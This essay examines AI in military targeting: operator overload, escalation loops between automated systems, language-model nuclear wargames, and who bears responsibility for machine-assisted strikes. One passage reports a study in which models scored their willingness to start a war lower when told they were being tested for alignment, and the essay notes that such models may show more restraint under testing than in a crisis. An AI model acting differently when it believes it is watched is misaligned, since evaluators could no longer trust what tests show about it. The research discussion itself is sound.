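An operator supervising 20 drones may not have time to catch such an error if they all react to it together. Suppose each drone needs her attention for 20 seconds every ten minutes. She is then busy for 400 of every 600 seconds, and can keep up if the requests are spread out. But a false launcher in the shared picture could trigger strike requests from all 20 drones at once, and she would need almost seven minutes to examine them. If the requests expire after two minutes, she can examine only six.

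If she is in the loop, the other 14 requests lapse, but if she is only on the loop, those 14 drones attack. If the display grouped requests by target, she could see that all 20 concerned the same vehicle and reject them together, but she could approve them together just as easily.

Larger swarms make the problem worse. At the same rate of requests, 500 drones would need about 17 operators working without a break. Yet according to Laird, one attraction of autonomous weapons is that they would remove the need for large rotating teams of trained pilots. One person could supervise 500 drones only if each needed about a second of attention every ten minutes, which is too little time to examine a target.

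In two US Navy tests off California in 2025, vehicles surprised their operators, although neither test involved a swarm or an attack. On 23 June, a drone boat capsized the support boat towing it out of a harbour. According to the Navy's account in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" and accelerated past the support boat. The captain, whom rescuers pulled from the water, declined medical attention.

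The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* attributes the command to a human participant. On either account, software did not choose a dangerous course. The boats were tightly coupled by a tow, so a mistaken command to one endangered the person in the other.

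The second incident, in July, is closer to an error between machines. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

### Replies that grow or fade

Between opponents, the danger can grow even if nobody misidentifies anything. Imagine two countries whose drones patrol a shared border. Each side's system watches how many drones the other sends and answers with a fixed multiple of that number. If the first side sends 10 and the multiple is r, the size of reply n is

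10 × rⁿ

| Reply | Each side answers at 1.2 times | Each side answers at 0.8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Opening move | 10 drones | 10 drones |
| 5th | 25 | 3.3 |
| 10th | 62 | 1.1 |
| 20th | 383 | 0.1 |

Consider two opposing systems that each respond to the other's last action with 20% more force. A commander could defend that margin as ordinary caution, and testers who examined either system alone would find that it worked as specified. The escalation occurs because the systems react to each other. If people have to approve each response and this takes six hours, 20 responses take five days, and diplomats have time to intervene. At three seconds per response, the same 20 take one minute.

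If the two sides respond with different multiples, the outcome depends on the product of the two. If one side's multiple is 1.2 and the other's is 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the exchange slowly fades. A side facing a multiple of 1.2 can therefore stop the growth alone by keeping its own multiple below about 0.83, but it has to accept being outnumbered for a while.

Misreading can keep two sides in conflict even when both respond cautiously. Suppose each side replies with 0.8 times as many drones as the other just sent, plus five more because it mistakes routine activity for hostile preparation. The exchange settles at 25 drones per reply and never ends. Real forces would run out of drones, and leaders can change the rules once they see what is happening, so the model describes only the start of a crisis, when leaders have had the least time to see it.

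Laird gives several reasons to expect multiples above one. A system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a pause as an opening to attack, even if the enemy meant it to signal restraint. In the border example, such a system would answer a smaller move with a larger one. A state that fears defeat at machine speed also has reason to strike first.

The two sides may also disagree about what kind of war they are fighting. In Laird's hypothetical example, NATO swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, as part of an effort to expel an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks. Although the swarms hit only the targets NATO assigned them, Moscow might think NATO was trying to disarm those forces and consider using nuclear weapons before it lost the ability to.

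The think tank CNAS (2021) says AI systems could threaten international stability even when they work properly, by speeding up combat beyond human control. Some American writers call this "hyperwar", and some Chinese scholars call it a battlefield "singularity".

### Thirteen minutes on the stock market

The best-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another in a loop comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, in what is called the flash crash, prices on American markets collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official inquiry's sequence of events and analyses the trading records.

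At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such a rule can create a feedback loop, because when other traders' programs buy the contracts and quickly resell them, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though no new buyers want to keep the contracts.

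The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Traders who bought to resell within the day could not absorb that many, as their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000. By 2:45:28 the orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and were almost back to their earlier level by 3:08. But the pause covered only the futures market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

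Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The case is a useful parallel because the programs' ordinary behaviour was not enough to stop the fall, so the crash did not require them to malfunction.

Markets are an imperfect comparison for war, and most of the differences make war look more dangerous. An exchange can pause all trading without the traders' consent and without knowing what went wrong. No authority can do this to two armies, and a ceasefire requires each side to believe that the other will stop too. Low prices also attract buyers, which helps a market recover, while a weakened enemy may attract another attack. However, armies have fewer links between them than traders do, and a government can order its own systems to hold fire.

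### People and machines on both sides of a wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, examined such loops in a wargame. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. Making a system more autonomous may look firm to an opponent, but it also removes a chance for a person to stop the system's next response.

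The report concludes that different mixes of human and machine decision-makers could change how a crisis escalates, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate. The border example suggests why the mix matters. If one side's machines reply in three seconds and the other side's officers take ten minutes, the exchange moves at the officers' pace only if the machines wait for an answer. If the machines keep attacking, the slower side has a strong reason to automate its own systems.

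The researchers called their work exploratory. One wargame can't establish how often this would happen, but it showed that people who controlled the settings could still lose control of the pace. Another result was more favourable to autonomy: replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally, though crewed systems may deter an enemy better.

### From early language models to Payne's nuclear crises

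In more recent studies, language models play the leaders. These studies test how a model would advise or decide, turn by turn, and reveal little about weapons that react in seconds. In the border example, they provide evidence about the size of each reply but not its speed.

An early and influential study by Rivera and colleagues in 2024 tested five language models by having them run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the study as finding that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and some sudden escalations went as far as nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models.

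Comparisons with people have produced mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national security experts (107 in an early version of the paper) in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game about Taiwan from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, the human team was more aggressive than the AI team. China backed down against the human team but invaded when it faced the AI team. One game proves little about people or AI, but it suggests that a more restrained response does not always calm an opponent.

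In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran the most detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

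At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. When a player took a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

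All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once, when Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. The accident rule caused the other two. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had acted with more restraint than it announced for many turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini's prediction was reasonable given GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour, and GPT-5.2's choice had a limit, but the two combined with one accident to produce a war without that limit.

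In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing and won none. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the deadlines' effect from that of other features of those scenarios.

Under the same rules, escalation also depended on which models played each other. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the 21 games, or 20 of them, so this was the only game without their use. When Claude played itself, nuclear use began on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7.

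### Are the games about war or about the rules?

Sceptics have good reasons not to treat Payne's 95% as a forecast. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Published nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing they would use them, and private doubts rarely reach the training data.

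In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation instead. In their own simulation of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again when one side, Red, was given tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson stress that they ran each version only a few times. Payne's players, unlike theirs, had defined goals and a menu of actions, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They propose testing both with a few hundred runs of one model.

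They also point out that wargames push players towards action, which real crises often do not. Payne's games all produced a winner, and a player facing defeat on the last turn could launch a nuclear strike without facing the consequences in a later turn. In one scenario, Payne told players that an opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this when it threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

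Wording alone can change a model's answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 answers. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and it fell for every model.

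The sentence also changed which factors most affected the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. The weight on civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin's models had no opponent to respond to, so their low scores do not contradict Payne's results, and Chupilkin warns against taking them as evidence that the models are safe for military use.

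These findings weaken the claim that language models are aggressive by nature, but they are less reassuring about military use. An armed force would give its software objectives, deadlines and a list of permitted actions, which is closer to Payne's game and to League and Dawson's last version than to a game where players set their own goals. If a military told a model that it was being tested for safety, the model might also show more restraint than it would in a crisis.

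*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, reports AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. This is some evidence that escalation to all-out war is not inevitable, though a limited nuclear exchange would still be a catastrophe.

States also have reasons for restraint that a simulation may leave out. Leaders have to live with the consequences, and no government wants its own machines to start a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping human control over nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover the drones and air defences that might begin an exchange, and in Laird's Kaliningrad example a conventional attack raises the nuclear danger.

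Faster information can also calm a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis from ten minutes to two, leaders have 28 minutes instead of 20. But they gain no time if the response is automatic, and a false alarm could make them act when there is no attack. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five.

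## Who is responsible for a decision shared with a machine

When Stanislav Petrov dismissed the missile warning in 1983, the judgment was clearly his. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports Admiral Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision on strikes, which likewise means that a person approved each one. Whether that person deserves the blame if a strike kills the wrong people is a separate question.

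Philosophers usually set three conditions for holding someone responsible for a harm. They must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out. They must have had control, meaning a real choice between alternatives. And what they did or failed to do must have helped cause the harm.

A decision shared with software can weaken all three. An officer who sees the label "launcher" but not the images behind it knows the software's conclusion but not the facts. She can refuse the strike, but she may have only seconds to decide and a list of options that the software has already narrowed. Her part in causing the strike can also be unclear. Suppose three reviewers examine a target and two approvals are enough. If all of them approve a fuel lorry, each can truthfully say that the strike would have gone ahead without her approval.

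These reasons lessen blame but do not always remove it. For example, an officer who could have opened the images but didn't bother cannot plead ignorance.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as described in its manual, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operator has control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do.

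Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while they work. He imagines a Mars vehicle that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle chose its route from experience gained after landing. Neither could have predicted the accident. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to improve, so its designer must allow them.

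An armed force can avoid part of this problem by freezing a model before release, so that it does not learn in use and testers can measure how often it fails. But Matthias points out that a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Testers find out how the model behaves only in the cases they try.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. With Matthias's point about control added, the argument runs as follows:

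1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
3. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less its programmers and its commander can foresee and control what it does.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because punishment requires suffering and the weapon does not suffer.
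5. Therefore, once a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody is fairly responsible for the deaths it causes, and an army should not use it.

Sparrow defends the opening premise mainly by appealing to respect. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. The premise allows for freak accidents because it concerns only weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

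Matthias does not share Sparrow's conclusion. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find new ways to assign responsibility for them.

Sparrow's argument is mainly about autonomous weapons, but he says a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks each object as friend or foe. If the software marks a friend as a foe and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible.

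### Replies to the argument

Sparrow acknowledges that armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible for choosing to use an autonomous weapon. Artillery commanders already answer for shells that land off target. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong object once in every 200 launches, a commander who orders 200 launches should expect about one such attack. She cannot know which launch it will be, but she accepts the risk when she gives the order.

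Sparrow agrees that the commander can be held responsible if "autonomous" means only that people can't fully predict the weapon. He thinks this fails if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander would be blamed for a choice she didn't make. He compares such weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers choose whom to shoot, so the adults who sent them are not fully in control, but the children are too young to bear the blame.

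*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, holds that the gap argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One way to press the objection is to argue that a weapon should bear the blame if it really makes a decision, but that if its behaviour is only unpredictable, it is like a stray shell and the commander is responsible.

The example of child soldiers does suggest that something can lie between those two cases. But it also supports Sparrow's critics, because people blame the adults who send children into battle, and recruiting children under 15 is a war crime. Sparrow could answer that the adults are guilty of recruiting the children, not of each killing. The disagreement is therefore over whether someone must answer for each death or only for creating the risk. The practice with artillery suggests that answering for the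 risk is often enough, provided the commander had a fair idea of how large it was.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would ensure that someone is responsible, and it would give a general a strong reason to inspect a weapon before agreeing. But if the weapon failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the general would be punished because she had agreed to take the blame, even though she had done nothing wrong.

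Another reply is that several people can share responsibility without any of it vanishing. If two guards agree to leave a gate open and a thief gets in, neither is only half to blame for the theft. This reply works well when each person did something seriously wrong, but if each lapse was trivial, the small amounts of blame may seem far too little for the deaths that followed.

Organisations and states can also be liable when no individual is. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting legal responsibility. Four years earlier, an American appeals court had rejected relatives' claims against the government and the companies that built Aegis. The payment shows that a state can compensate people without finding anyone guilty, but it does less to meet Sparrow's demand for an explanation, because a settlement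 can be reached without establishing who did what.

Large human bureaucracies already have responsibility gaps. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to tell who should answer for it. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others, but this did little to settle who was responsible for a faulty method and several outdated databases. The problem predates AI, but that is no reason to make it worse. Software may do so because an investigator can ask a clerk why she left an entry unchanged, while the weights of a neural network contain no such explanation.

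### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

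One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part.

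Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

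Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which an operator seemed able to step in.

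A mistaken air strike fits that description, and the officer who pressed "approve" is the obvious person to blame. The Vincennes investigation similarly focused on the captain rather than the contractor. Still, the nearest person is sometimes at fault, as the captain's adviser was when he did not check his own console. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and her concept applies only when the blame exceeds the operator's control. Showing this requires evidence of what the operator saw and could have done.

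### Distributed agency and the people who integrate systems

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, questions whether it makes sense to separate the person's decision from the machine's. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that agency, the ability to make choices and act, is distributed across both and arises from their interaction. For example, an analyst looks where the software has put a mark, but earlier analysts taught the software where to put its marks. In some working arrangements, people still do most of the choosing, while in others the software's output largely determines the decision.

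Bode notes that international law has to be addressed to human beings, and she mentions sharing responsibility among the people who design and use a system. She does not conclude that machines should share the blame. She also warns that the person in the loop may officially remain the decision-maker for choices they had little influence over, as in Elish's crumple zone.

Her account describes well how such decisions come about, but it does not show who should answer for them. If part of the agency belongs to the interaction itself, nobody can punish that part or ask it for reasons. An armed force could even use the idea to excuse itself by saying that "the system" decided. To avoid this, investigators would have to trace the interaction back to the people who set it up.

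Many of those people are integrators, who connect new software to an organisation's existing databases, displays and procedures. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that researchers and the public neglect them. When something goes wrong, people usually blame the developers for "design faults" or the officers for "user error". But someone also decided which data the software would receive, how much of its output would appear on the screen and what the officers would learn about its limits.

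Integrators may have less power than this suggests. Müller and colleagues describe them as caught between developers who may know little about war and senior officials who may know little about software. The officials can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, so integrators may keep quiet about a risk. Users may also ask for changes that hide problems. In 2003, users of an American military planning tool kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided its more flexible but more complicated method.

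Müller and colleagues stress that nobody can check what would have happened if a decision to go to war had been different. Integrators of targeting software are easier to hold to account in one respect, because investigators can usually find out what a building really was.

### Five defensible mistakes

Suppose an army stored rockets in a warehouse and then moved out. Displaced families now live there. A data clerk on the opposing side receives a report of the change and files it under the building's new number, as the rules require. Nobody has told her that the building also has an entry under its old number, which still lists it as a rocket store.

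A developer writes targeting software that treats every entry as current unless someone marks it closed, and says so in the manual. An integrator removes the entry dates from the display because officers complained about clutter. An analyst has eight minutes to check the site. He sees lorries at the loading doors in a hazy image and confirms that the site is a rocket store, but the lorries are delivering food. The commander trusts her staff's checks and approves the strike, one of 40 she approves that day, and the missile kills 30 people.

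| Position | Who is responsible | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Perhaps nobody | No one person both knew the building's new use and controlled the strike |
| Responsibility for deploying | The commander | She chose to rely on the software and accepted the risk of error |
| Advance acceptance | The senior officer who signed for the system | The officer promised to answer for it |
| Shared responsibility | All five, to different degrees | Each could have taken more care |
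| Organisational liability | The armed force and its government | They made the rules that connected the five mistakes |
| Moral crumple zone | The analyst gets the blame, probably unfairly | He was the last to examine the building but had little time or information |
| Distributed agency | People across design, integration and use | The decision arose from how their work fitted together |

The responsibility gap in this case is an example of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, with software making one of the connections between people. It does not come from machine autonomy. The software did what its manual said, so under Matthias's rule for ordinary machines, responsibility passes to the operator. But a manual can give operators control only if they know what it says. The analyst had no reason to know that the software assumed every entry was current, and the integrator had removed the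 date that might have made him suspicious.

Mistakes that are unlikely for any one target can also become predictable over a whole campaign. Suppose that 1% of entries are out of date and that analysts catch half of these. The risk for each target is then 0.5%, which an analyst might reasonably consider low. But a commander who approves 40 targets a day should expect a strike based on an out-of-date entry about once every five days. Someone responsible for the whole campaign could therefore have foreseen deaths like those at the warehouse, even though nobody could have foreseen those particular deaths.

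The case is therefore strongest against the commander, or against superiors who set the pace and could see the overall results. If the army had measured the error rate, they knew the risk and accepted it; if not, they have to explain why they approved 40 strikes a day without finding out. The integrator's defense is also weaker than it first appears, because one change to the display affected every target. The clerk has the best excuse, since she followed the rules and could not see what the software would do with the old entry.

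### What the law can reach

Legally, a state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. This rule suits the warehouse case well, because a court could consider whether the force as a whole did everything feasible to verify the target, without having to find one person whose mistake explains the deaths. However, it is difficult to find a court with authority over the state, since many states accept such authority only in limited cases.

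Criminal law requires a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. It makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, so an honest belief that the warehouse held rockets would normally be a defence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, but not negligence. The UN mission applied the recklessness standard to the Minab strike. If five people each act carelessly, their combined mistakes do not make any one of them guilty of acting recklessly or intentionally.

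Under command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* explains that it is hard to hold a commander responsible for an atrocity that she did not order and could not have foreseen or prevented. The obstacle in the warehouse case is even more basic, because she has no crime to answer for if none of her subordinates committed one. Treating the software as a subordinate would not help, because software cannot form a criminal intention.

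The commander could still be guilty of her own reckless conduct. If her staff had told her that about one strike in 200 was based on an out-of-date entry, and she had cancelled the checks to save time, a prosecutor would have a much better case.

Military discipline can punish lesser faults. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence. But such discipline is easier to use against an analyst in uniform than against a developer at a private company, so it could produce the crumple zone that Elish describes.

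### Why records matter

To divide responsibility for the warehouse strike, an investigator would need the history of the database entry, the software's manual, the reason for removing the date, and a copy of what the analyst saw. If none of this survives, the clearest remaining fact may be who approved the strike. Poor records therefore tend to shift blame towards whoever gave final approval.

In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. According to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said the same month that machine learning had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. But when Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian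 harm, and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

The two statements are compatible, because Moore could have known that the software helped with the operation as a whole even if no one had recorded its part in each strike. But only a record for each strike would show whether the software had marked the place where al-Rawi died, and what the people who checked that mark had done.

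Some of these gaps predate the use of AI. In an earlier report, Task & Purpose found that the US military kept no central count of its air strikes, so anyone who wanted a total had to request records from each command and service. When AI is involved, investigators also need records of the software's version, data and settings, which may all have changed by the time they ask.

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Reviewers cannot tell from a log that records only the approval whether the person who gave it really checked the decision.

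Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose decision logs that others can audit. They expect responsibility to become diffuse once systems select and carry out actions within a set mission, and even harder to attribute at the highest level of autonomy. Müller and colleagues recommend that integrators have comprehensive documentation and clear rules of accountability. A useful log would include what the software displayed, what it left out, and who approved the result. But the armed force usually controls access to the log, which remains a problem even if the log is complete.

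*Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Pete Hegseth whether Maven had helped identify the school in Minab as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting. If Central Command kept no record of what Maven showed the staff who approved the site, investigators would have to rely on the memories of those staff, who have reason to protect themselves.

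## What happens to the moral judgment of the people in the team

Some philosophers and military teachers fear that officers who leave hard decisions to software will gradually lose the ability to make them. Others reply that people judge badly in battle anyway, and that some loss of skill may be worth accepting if fewer civilians die.

### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is the loss of practical skill in moral judgment through lack of use. The term adapts an idea from the study of factories, where automated tools made machinists' skills less valuable. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied it to armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013).

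Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that virtues such as honesty and courage are habits. People acquire them by repeated practice, at first with guidance from someone who already has them. Practice also teaches people to see what a situation demands. For example, even a soldier with good intentions has to learn what restraint requires when a stranger runs towards a checkpoint. If machines make most decisions about force, soldiers get less of this practice.

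Vallor does not think that keeping a person on the loop solves the problem. In her view, supervisors are qualified to override a decision only if they have often made similar decisions themselves and learned from the results. Approving and vetoing teaches them much less, especially if they have a fraction of a second for each decision or watch dozens of drones. Officers who learned their trade before the software arrived might supervise it well, but their successors may have no experience except supervising.

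In the earlier example of the four-part check, an officer who read the evidence correctly 70% of the time stopped 30% of wrong strikes. If lack of practice lowered her accuracy in reading the evidence to 50%, she would stop only 22%.

John Ringquist and David Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, extend the argument to decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They use Aristotle's term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to deliberate well about what to do in a particular case. Aristotle distinguished it from technical skill, which produces a result by fixed rules. A commander who routinely accepts good recommendations may therefore make better decisions but become a worse judge, because accepting them also forms a habit. Ringquist and Thompson concede that an officer who ignores a useful tool lacks prudence, and they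 want staffs to practise planning with and without AI.

Soldiers need more than technical skill to act on a number on a screen. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* what a soldier should make of a "59% chance of attack". Training in statistics can help the soldier understand the figure, but whether 59% justifies killing someone depends on who might be harmed and what could happen if the soldier waits.

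In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) also expects military ethics to erode as autonomous weapons take over the work through which soldiers learn it. But these are predictions, and none of these authors measured officers' moral skill before and after they started using such systems. Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it. For example, office computers took over filing and copying and left many workers with more demanding jobs. In a later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, she argues that technology could also improve moral skills, though she doubts that market and cultural forces favour this.

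The effect on an officer's moral judgment probably depends on which cases the software handles. If it handles the clear ones and sends her the doubtful ones, she gets more practice with hard decisions, although a beginner may need to start with the clear ones. If it handles the hard cases because they are urgent, she practises only on those where judgment matters least. To improve, she also needs to learn the results of her decisions. An officer who approved strikes for years under the older, slower process but never learned who died may have developed little skill that using the software could erode.

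Vallor thinks the loss would matter even if machines made equally good decisions. Ideals such as honour and compassion help distinguish soldiers from hired killers, and she argues that these ideals make a lasting peace and a soldier's return to civilian life easier. This is a reason to care about more than the death toll, but it is hard to weigh against the lives that a more accurate system might save.

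### What cadets chose and how responsible they felt

Deskilling would take years to show, but experiments can test whether people's choices and sense of responsibility change as soon as a machine joins the decision. Salatino, Caspar and colleagues ran one such experiment with military cadets (*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, 2025). The cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, based on whether enemies were present and how much collateral damage an attack risked. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. Only some trials posed a moral conflict.

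The researchers measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, both directly and indirectly. A direct measure asks people how responsible they feel, but they may give the answer that sounds right. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains a common indirect measure, which is based on how people perceive time. When people act voluntarily, they perceive the interval between the action and its effect as shorter than when the same movement is involuntary. Psychologists call this intentional binding and treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

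The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, including the conservative one. A cautious machine may therefore prevent some bad strikes and still weaken the operator's sense that the decision is hers. The indirect measure of agency was higher in the morally difficult trials than in the easier ones. This does not contradict the fall in reported responsibility, which comes from comparing work with and without AI.

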